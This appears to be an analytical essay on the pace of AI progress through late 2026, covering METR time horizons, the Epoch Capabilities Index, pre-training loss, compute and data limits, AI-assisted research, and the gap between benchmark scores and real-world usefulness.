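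Before the revision, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt took this as progress perhaps 50% faster than before, but still much slower than some arguments about RL had led him to think possible.

The revision itself changed the measured pace of progress. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Measured horizons then became shorter for older models and longer for newer ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the older tasks and 91-fold on the revised ones, so the doubling time between these two models fell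 from 172 days to 151.

METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things. On the revised tasks, the post-2023 doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, although METR describes the trend as 20% more rapid.

The matching figures of 196 days are weaker evidence than they appear, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks and instead combined their old estimates with the new ones. If those models' horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the long-run doubling time would have been shorter too.

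### Faster growth, less certain minutes

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, the same rate *METR Time Horizons* reported at the start of 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay predicted a return to the older pace, which had not happened by November, but METR's figures don't clearly show a second acceleration either.

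A growth rate is meaningful only when all the models attempted the same tasks, so comparing the February and November results can wrongly suggest a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and the best public models in November had horizons of up to 27 hours. That is little more than one doubling in nine months, which looks far slower than the trend. But the 27-hour figure comes from new and harder tasks, and the January revision had already shown that changing the tasks can cut a model's horizon by more than half. The February estimate was also extremely uncertain.

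Long horizons are hard to measure because few tasks are long enough, and people have seldom been timed completing them. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole set used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra attributed the wide interval for Opus 4.6 partly to the benchmark being nearly saturated. METR warned in March that results also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solve more of the tasks.

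ErnestScribbler tested how much METR's results depend on the human completion time for each task, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling times still changed by less than 10%.

An error that changes every task's recorded time by the same factor does not affect the doubling time, but an error that varies with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and METR would have understated the pace of progress. Suppose the correct time is proportional to the recorded time raised to a power $k$. The true doubling time is then the measured one divided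 by $k$, so a $k$ of 1.1 would reduce it from 131 days to 119.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability don't rely on METR's assumption about task difficulty, yet they follow the same pattern, so that assumption is unlikely to have created the acceleration. Neither METR's calculation nor theirs uses release dates.

### The ECI in late 2026

The ECI gives a second view of the same period. Its best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index.

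Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150 when it recalculates the index, which makes GPT-5 a convenient baseline for measuring the recent pace. Fable 5.2 arrived 15 months later and scored 24 points more, a rate of about 19 points a year. At the earlier rate, the best score would have been about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was five to six months ahead of the trend.

A 6-point lead is not large, given that the intervals for top models in Epoch AI's December 2025 records are often 6 or 7 points wide. But models from two developers reached about the same score within weeks of each other, so the lead is less likely to be a lucky result for one model.

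The pace on the ECI also agrees fairly well with METR's. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* equates 5 points with a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023, and 19 points a year is a doubling every 96 days. METR's November figure of 110 days is between the two. The two measures are not fully independent, since both lean towards programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The conversion rate may also have changed since the index launched.

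### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models can't show how fast companies are improving the models they have not released. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews there. The public part of the evidence rests on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures for the rate of progress since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate:

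| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. Its multiple of 1.9 is therefore a much stronger claim than Epoch AI's similar multiple, which used 2022 to 2024 as the baseline.

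METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The ECI supports the lower figure, since 19 points a year is also about 1.4 times 14.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He argues that this explanation no longer works once unreleased internal models are included, and the estimated multiple rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Epoch AI faced the same distinction between a single jump and a steeper slope with reasoning models, but in this case outsiders can't test the additional models.

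METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

If AI is responsible for most of the doubling, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, and their growth rates add:

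$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{algorithms}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. Doubling the total to 4 without faster growth in compute would require algorithms to contribute 3 units, three times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers' work must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

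Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weak support because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers' work must increase about sixfold if it counts for half of the process, but less than fourfold if it counts for 70%. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

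Few outsiders can check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR also had to leave out important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

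METR took no payment from Anthropic and was willing to publish a complaint about the redactions, both of which count in its favour. But the evidence for the doubling is a company's internal index and a small team's judgement, whereas anyone can examine the data behind the ECI and Time Horizon 1.1. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic has sped up, but much less certain that its pace has doubled or that AI caused four-fifths of the speed-up.

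### Does the speed-up only reflect what developers train for?

Epoch AI raises the best objection to its own result, which is that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their RL. WeirdML V2, the only measure with unusual working conditions, did not accelerate. Most of the public evidence about Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers.

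One form of the objection is that models have learned to do well on particular benchmarks without becoming much more capable. Developers can optimise for a benchmark, and Epoch AI admits that this inflates the ECI of some models. But if that were the main cause of the measured gains, progress should have looked much slower whenever testers introduced new tasks. Horizons on METR's new tasks in November 2026 were still growing about tenfold a year.

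More plausibly, the gains are real but mostly confined to work whose results are easy to check. These measures don't refute this, which limits how far anyone should generalise from them. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, although models still trail people on some that require judgement. METR has not shown that progress on hard-to-score tasks also sped up.

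WeirdML V2 is the best evidence that the acceleration was narrow, but it still shows steady improvement. It therefore casts doubt on whether progress sped up everywhere, without suggesting a plateau. On the ECI, GPT-4's record stood for almost a year before another model beat it by less than a point. From April 2024 to November 2025, no record lasted as long as four months. A slowdown that began in the autumn of 2026 could still be too recent to detect, and a stall in work that nobody scores would not appear in any of these measures.

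## Will the causes of past gains keep producing them?

AI models improve because developers put more computing power, data and research into them. A trend in capability over time can therefore last only as long as those inputs keep growing or new ones take their place.

Suppose that each doubling of input $i$ adds $k_i$ to capability, and that the input doubles $n_i$ times a year. Capability then rises each year by

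$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k_1 n_1 + k_2 n_2 + k_3 n_3 + \dots$$

A chart of capability shows only the combined effect of all the inputs. One input can stall unnoticed while another makes up for it, and progress can slow suddenly when a fast-growing input reaches its limit. Someone who knew how much each input contributed could foresee a slowdown that no one could predict by fitting a curve to past scores. Outsiders have only rough estimates of these contributions, because AI companies keep most of the figures secret.

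### The pre-training scare of 2024

For years the main input was pre-training. Developers found that larger models, trained on more text with more computing power, predicted unseen text better, and that they could calculate the improvement in advance. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, the company treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold step.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The next month, Ilya Sutskever told a machine-learning conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because computing power kept growing but there was only one internet to learn from. In the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted how abruptly industry insiders had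 changed their story, but thought it premature to conclude that scaling was over. They expected inference compute to bring real gains, mainly on problems with clear answers. In January, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the path to better models, just as companies were turning to other methods.

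OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Anthropic published figures in December 2026 that show what the larger run achieved, and the Japanese news site oaoage reproduces them in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lower loss is better.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
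| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, so better pre-training still raised scores. But o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in loss, and o3 gained 22. The reports of disappointment were roughly right about pre-training, but it was wrong to infer that AI had stopped improving. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

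Epoch AI's own index gives o3 a slightly lower score of 147, so the exact gains depend on the version of the index. Only a much larger error would change the order of the four models.

### Pre-training picks up again

Outsiders could only guess at the pre-training trend until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on limits to progress based partly on this measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss, or log-perplexity, over $N$ tokens is

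$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40.5% for the correct token, and 0.876 to 41.6%. The difference is small, but it is an average over a whole text, most of which is easy to predict.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten.

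The data support both the pessimists of 2024 and those who expected pre-training to recover. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning, but pre-training then began to improve quickly again.

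Rapid progress after a long stall may not continue. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied those two years of research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described that month's new model, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If this is right, OpenAI was catching up, and its recent pace is a poor guide to its progress in 2027.

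Anthropic's loss curve gives this explanation some support. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because the loss had already been falling in earlier years. Anthropic therefore had less to catch up on. But catching up may not fully explain the faster decline, because 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss then dropped sharply in an unreleased model from November.

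The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be partly a measurement error, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some progress in the early years. But the change happened in 2024, so it can't explain a faster fall in 2026.

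The chart also leaves out the computing power used in training. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against it, but OpenAI has not published the figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the recent fall came from much larger runs or from better methods. If the runs grew a hundredfold, the same fall would be evidence of diminishing returns.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index rose faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. The equation above allows this. If RL and longer reasoning contributed most of the gains up to 2025, and pre-training contributed more of them in 2026, the total could have kept rising at about the same pace. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, makes the related point that loss does not depend on RL at all. A plateau or a faster fall in loss is therefore weak evidence of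 a plateau or a coming leap in capability.

### Reinforcement learning meets its budget

Reinforcement learning (RL) made up for the stall in pre-training, but it grew quickly because it started from almost no compute, and it can't keep growing that fast for long. When OpenAI introduced o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both RL training compute and reasoning during answers by another order of magnitude.

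Models also learn far less from each unit of computing power in RL than in pre-training. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RL, it may write 100,000 tokens in an attempt to solve a problem and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information and doesn't show which step went wrong. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, discusses Ord's estimate that RL might be a millionth as efficient as pre-training. That figure is uncertain because companies publish so little, but the difference in feedback explains why the gap would be large.

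Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for RL and increases that amount tenfold each year. If its total training compute stayed constant, RL would use all of it after two years. In the table, the total triples every year, so RL reaches the limit later.

| Year | Total compute | RL compute | RL's share | RL's growth in the past year | Left for pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | | 99 |
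| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3% | 10-fold | 290 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 11% | 10-fold | 800 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 37% | 10-fold | 1,700 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 100% | 8.1-fold | 0 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 24,300 | 100% | 3-fold | 0 |

From year 4 onwards, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute. If every doubling of RL compute adds the same amount of capability, RL's yearly contribution falls from 3.3 doublings' worth to 1.6. That is a marked slowdown but not a plateau. In practice the slowdown would begin earlier, because no company would give up pre-training altogether. By year 3, pre-training compute is already growing only about twofold a year instead of threefold.

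The early-2026 forecast that METR's time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months relied on this reasoning. The forecaster expected the boost from RL to fade during 2026 and disappear in 2027.

The faster growth has not faded so far. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold in ten months, compared with less than threefold at the older pace, so an immediate return to the older pace would probably have been visible. The forecast was wrong about when the slowdown would start, but it could still be right about 2027, its second year.

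RL may have reached its limit without causing a slowdown because better pre-training made up for it, or RL may have had more room to grow than the forecaster thought. These two possibilities lead to different forecasts for 2027, but outsiders can't tell which is right because companies don't publish the share of compute they use for RL.

If reasoning models stopped gaining their extra advantage, capability would probably still grow. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year on the ECI. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that is a little more than one doubling a year, far below the recent pace.

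### Can models keep thinking for longer?

Ord's best-known argument is that much of the early progress in reasoning models came from letting them work longer on each question, and that developers can't keep increasing that time at the same pace.

Earlier models answered almost at once, so developers could afford to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute. According to 80,000 Hours, which relies largely on Ord's analysis, this extra time produced more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models. Unlike RL training, which a developer pays for once, thinking time adds to the cost of every answer, and extending it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions would take more chips than the world has.

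The supply of inference compute is growing, but demand limits how much each task can use. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the number of tasks triples in a year, 4.6 times as much capacity allows only about 1.5 times as much work on each. Suppose thinking time had been growing tenfold a year and accounted for two-thirds of all gains. At 1.5-fold growth, it would contribute less than a fifth as much as before, and total progress would fall to about 46% of its former pace. Ord's argument therefore supports a slowdown by roughly half rather than a plateau.

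Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If demand exceeds that capacity, companies would have to raise prices, restrict use or give each task less thinking time.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this explanation of recent gains. A comment on the post suggests comparing the doubling time of inference costs with the doubling time of the horizon. Costs can rise without making the trend unsustainable, because the tasks are getting longer too. If a one-hour task costs $20 in computing power and a ten-hour task costs $200, the AI's cost per hour of human work replaced hasn't changed. The trend becomes unsustainable only if costs grow faster than the horizon. Some agents' costs were already close to unsustainable by early 2026,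 when running them for an hour could cost hundreds of dollars, about as much as hiring a software engineer, according to 80,000 Hours.

Models can also learn to use their thinking time better. METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how effectively they use long outputs, and that getting better at this could raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. A model that improved in this way could score higher without using more tokens. This is a hypothesis from an informal research note, but if it is right, Ord's limit applies to the amount of thinking, not its quality.

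Horizons kept growing in 2026, which counts against the pessimistic forecast that people drew from Ord's argument but does not show that Ord was wrong about 2024 and 2025.

### Is good data running out?

Stanford's AI100 panel claims that scaling is near its limits because computing power for frontier models costs too much and developers are running short of new, high-quality data. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel expects future gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Its claim about scaling therefore does not imply a plateau in AI.

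The worry about data is that larger pre-training runs need more text, but people write new text slowly. Developers can get more out of data, though, by choosing and cleaning it better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this has helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

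Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. A shortage of new text need not stop progress, because most of the gain came from improving the data, not just from adding computing power.

The experiment's largest runs were tiny by current standards, using $10^{19}$ operations, about a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$. Some improvements may help small models more than large ones, or the reverse. Filtering data may also bring smaller gains once developers have removed most of the junk. The result is a good reason to doubt that data has run out, but it can't be used to reliably forecast how fast data will improve at the frontier.

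Evidence from Anthropic is closer to the frontier. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and often far less, which is below what people usually assumed. If training runs of moderate size produced some of the year's best models, the cost of larger runs was not yet holding capability back. However, the figure covers only single training runs, and the experiments behind them may have used much more compute.

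Algorithmic progress has no obvious limit, but the timing of discoveries is hard to predict. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Such a forecast is hard to check in advance, whereas people can foresee limits on chips and power because chips and power stations take years to build.

### How long can computing power grow?

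In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so if sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

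Electricity is likely to become a tighter limit in the 2030s. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035 and would use more electricity than all American customers now buy. Chips that do more computing with the same power would ease this limit.

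According to 80,000 Hours, the years from 2028 to 2032 could be decisive for similar reasons. Until then AI companies can take chips, electricity and skilled staff from other industries. By 2032, at current growth rates, AI would already use a huge share of all three, and a single model might cost $1 trillion to train. Growth would then depend on how fast the world can build more chip factories and power stations. Investors might also stop funding AI sooner if its revenues are lower than they expected.

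The effect of such a slowdown on time horizons depends on how much of AI progress requires growth in computing power. The table starts from METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and assumes that this pace accompanied 3.3-fold growth in computing capacity. The second and third columns assume that progress slows in proportion to the number of compute doublings per year. The last two assume that half of progress continues regardless of compute growth. The waiting times show how long the horizon would take to grow from 27 hours, the longest among public models in November 2026, to 167 hours, a working month.

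| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time, all progress needs compute | Wait for a one-month horizon | Doubling time, half needs compute | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 196 days | 1.4 years | 196 days | 1.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | 255 days | 1.8 years | 222 days | 1.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 577 days | 4.2 years | 293 days | 2.1 years |
| None | no growth | never | 392 days | 2.8 years |

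These are illustrations, since global capacity is only a rough stand-in for the computing power behind any one model. A mild slowdown in compute makes little difference, but a severe one matters far more if algorithmic progress also depends on compute. It probably does, at least in part, because researchers test new ideas by training models.

The table's near-term projections are slower than the recent trend, in which horizons have doubled about every 110 days. At that rate, a one-month horizon would be less than ten months away, before most of the proposed limits on chips and power take effect. These limits are therefore better arguments for a slowdown around 2030 than for one in 2027.

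### Can AI's help with research replace other inputs?

AI can also do some of the work of improving AI. If better models speed up research enough, progress could continue or even accelerate after growth in other inputs slows.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Speeding up only one kind of work has a limited effect. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $m$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

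$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/m}$$

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the process would only be twice as fast. 80,000 Hours adds that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Even if AI writes 90% of a company's code, progress may only continue at its old pace.

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. A simple model makes this concrete. Let $r$ be the extra progress that each unit of progress causes by improving research. If other inputs supply $b$ units, the total is

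$$b(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1-r} \quad \text{for } r < 1$$

At $r = 1$ the process sustains itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to an $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2, which would add only 11% to 25% to the progress from other inputs. He still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and does not predict a plateau.

After Naam wrote in September 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If AI's earlier contribution was negligible, it now contributes 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, so $r$ is about 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's estimate but still well below 1. It could also change, since better models could raise $r$ and harder discoveries could lower it.

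Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, uses METR's findings to examine the feedback in three stages. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks how much improvements in AI increase research labour, how much that labour increases total research effort when computing power is fixed, and how much the extra effort improves AI. In the simple model, $r$ is the product of these three effects, so a small value for any one of them lowers $r$.

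Davidson now thinks better AI increases research labour much more than he had believed, but he only slightly revised his estimate of how labour affects total effort. A doubled pace without faster growth in compute rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel most of the benefit, but the shortage could still become serious later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. Davidson also thinks a given effort produces slightly more progress than he had expected, because RL made progress easier.

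He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating with fixed computing power "still could go either way". Even if it didn't, he expects automation to double or triple the pace of progress. Naam and Davidson therefore disagree much less about a plateau than about runaway acceleration, which neither treats as certain.

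Both estimates of $r$ depend on what caused the speed-up at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with entries up to late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers another cause. OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, when it began using RL on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later.

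The AECI scores fit this fairly well. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic gained 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, also with little change in loss. OpenAI's rate was about 24 points a year and Anthropic's about 15, so Anthropic was already gaining from later stages of training, but more slowly. However, METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not see.

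If Anthropic's progress sped up because the company adopted RL late, its faster pace will run into the same limits on RL compute as OpenAI's. If AI's help with research explains the speed-up, the faster pace could continue past those limits. If the pace doubled again at either company without a comparable change in training methods, the late adoption of RL would be hard to credit as the cause.

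## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Most benchmarks, like most reinforcement learning, use tasks that a computer can check, but much paid work can't be checked this way. Critics therefore argue that test scores are rising faster than usefulness, and that the trend in scores is a poor guide to when AI will do people's jobs. In the autumn of 2026, several organisations published data on how models perform at real work. The data show a large gap between performance on tests and performance at work, but they are much weaker evidence that the gap is growing.

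### Why scores can outrun usefulness

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) blame the gap partly on benchmark design. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, rather than models from people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers then sometimes train models specifically for these tests.

Benchmark tasks also tend to come with complete instructions. At work the goal is often unclear, and much of the necessary knowledge is in colleagues' heads. That is why METR's outside contractors were much slower than its own staff at repairing its code. A model also starts most jobs without this context.

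Errors are also more expensive at work than on a test, where a failure costs one mark. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ hours. If the person has to do the task after every failure, delegating saves on average

$$pT - c$$

With a three-hour task and half an hour of checking, delegation saves 11 minutes at a success rate of 23% and 53 minutes at 46%. Usefulness can therefore grow faster than the success rate. But if a share $u$ of the failures slip past the checker, and each costs $E$ hours to put right, the saving is

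$$pT - c - (1-p)uE$$

If the checker misses one failure in ten and each missed failure takes 20 hours to deal with, the agent with a 46% success rate wastes an average of 12 minutes per task. It would have to succeed more than half the time to be worth using, compared with 17% when the checker catches everything. Whether an agent is useful to a team therefore depends partly on how many failures the team misses and how much time each one takes.

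### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compares time horizons on METR's tasks with horizons on real research inside OpenAI and Google. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the success rates of AI agents on a company's own research tasks, and find the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time.
2. Take the ECI score of the company's model, and convert it into an 80% horizon on METR's tasks.
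3. Divide the second horizon by the first.

The horizon implied by the ECI was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon far surpasses people, the ratios were 111 and 114.

Naam also reconstructed a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. This was 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times his estimate of Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

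In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Twelve minutes seems very short by comparison, but the intern works under human direction, and OpenAI did not claim that it succeeds 80% of the time.

The success rates come from the November edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. They count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

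| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic curve, drawn through the middle of the two October bands, crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI is a fair reading of the company's data. His Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 13 October. The OpenAI data cannot be used to confirm that figure.

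### Why a two-hour horizon can shrink to 16 minutes

Many real tasks need a success rate above 50%, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* acknowledges in presenting METR's chart at 80%. The steepness of METR's curve determines how much shorter the 80% horizon is than the 50% horizon. Going from 50% to 80% success quadruples the odds of success, from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1. On the curve for OpenAI's agents, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, so quadrupling them takes three halvings, which shortens the horizon from 2 hours 13 minutes to about 16 minutes.

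The next table uses METR's original figures for GPT-5, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, it uses METR's first estimates, from before its correction in March.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR's tasks | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's tasks | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI's agents, real research | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 8 | 0.46 |

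The two horizons therefore differ widely whenever success depends on something other than length, not only in real work. At OpenAI, success depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. On the October curve, making a task about 40 times as long lowers the odds of success by the same amount.

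These rates also complicate the idea that AI does well wherever a computer can check the result. Developers can test serving code, yet agents fail at it three times out of four. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this as stumbling on core software engineering, where benchmark scores have risen fast.

### Can the objections close the gap?

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections to the comparison: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

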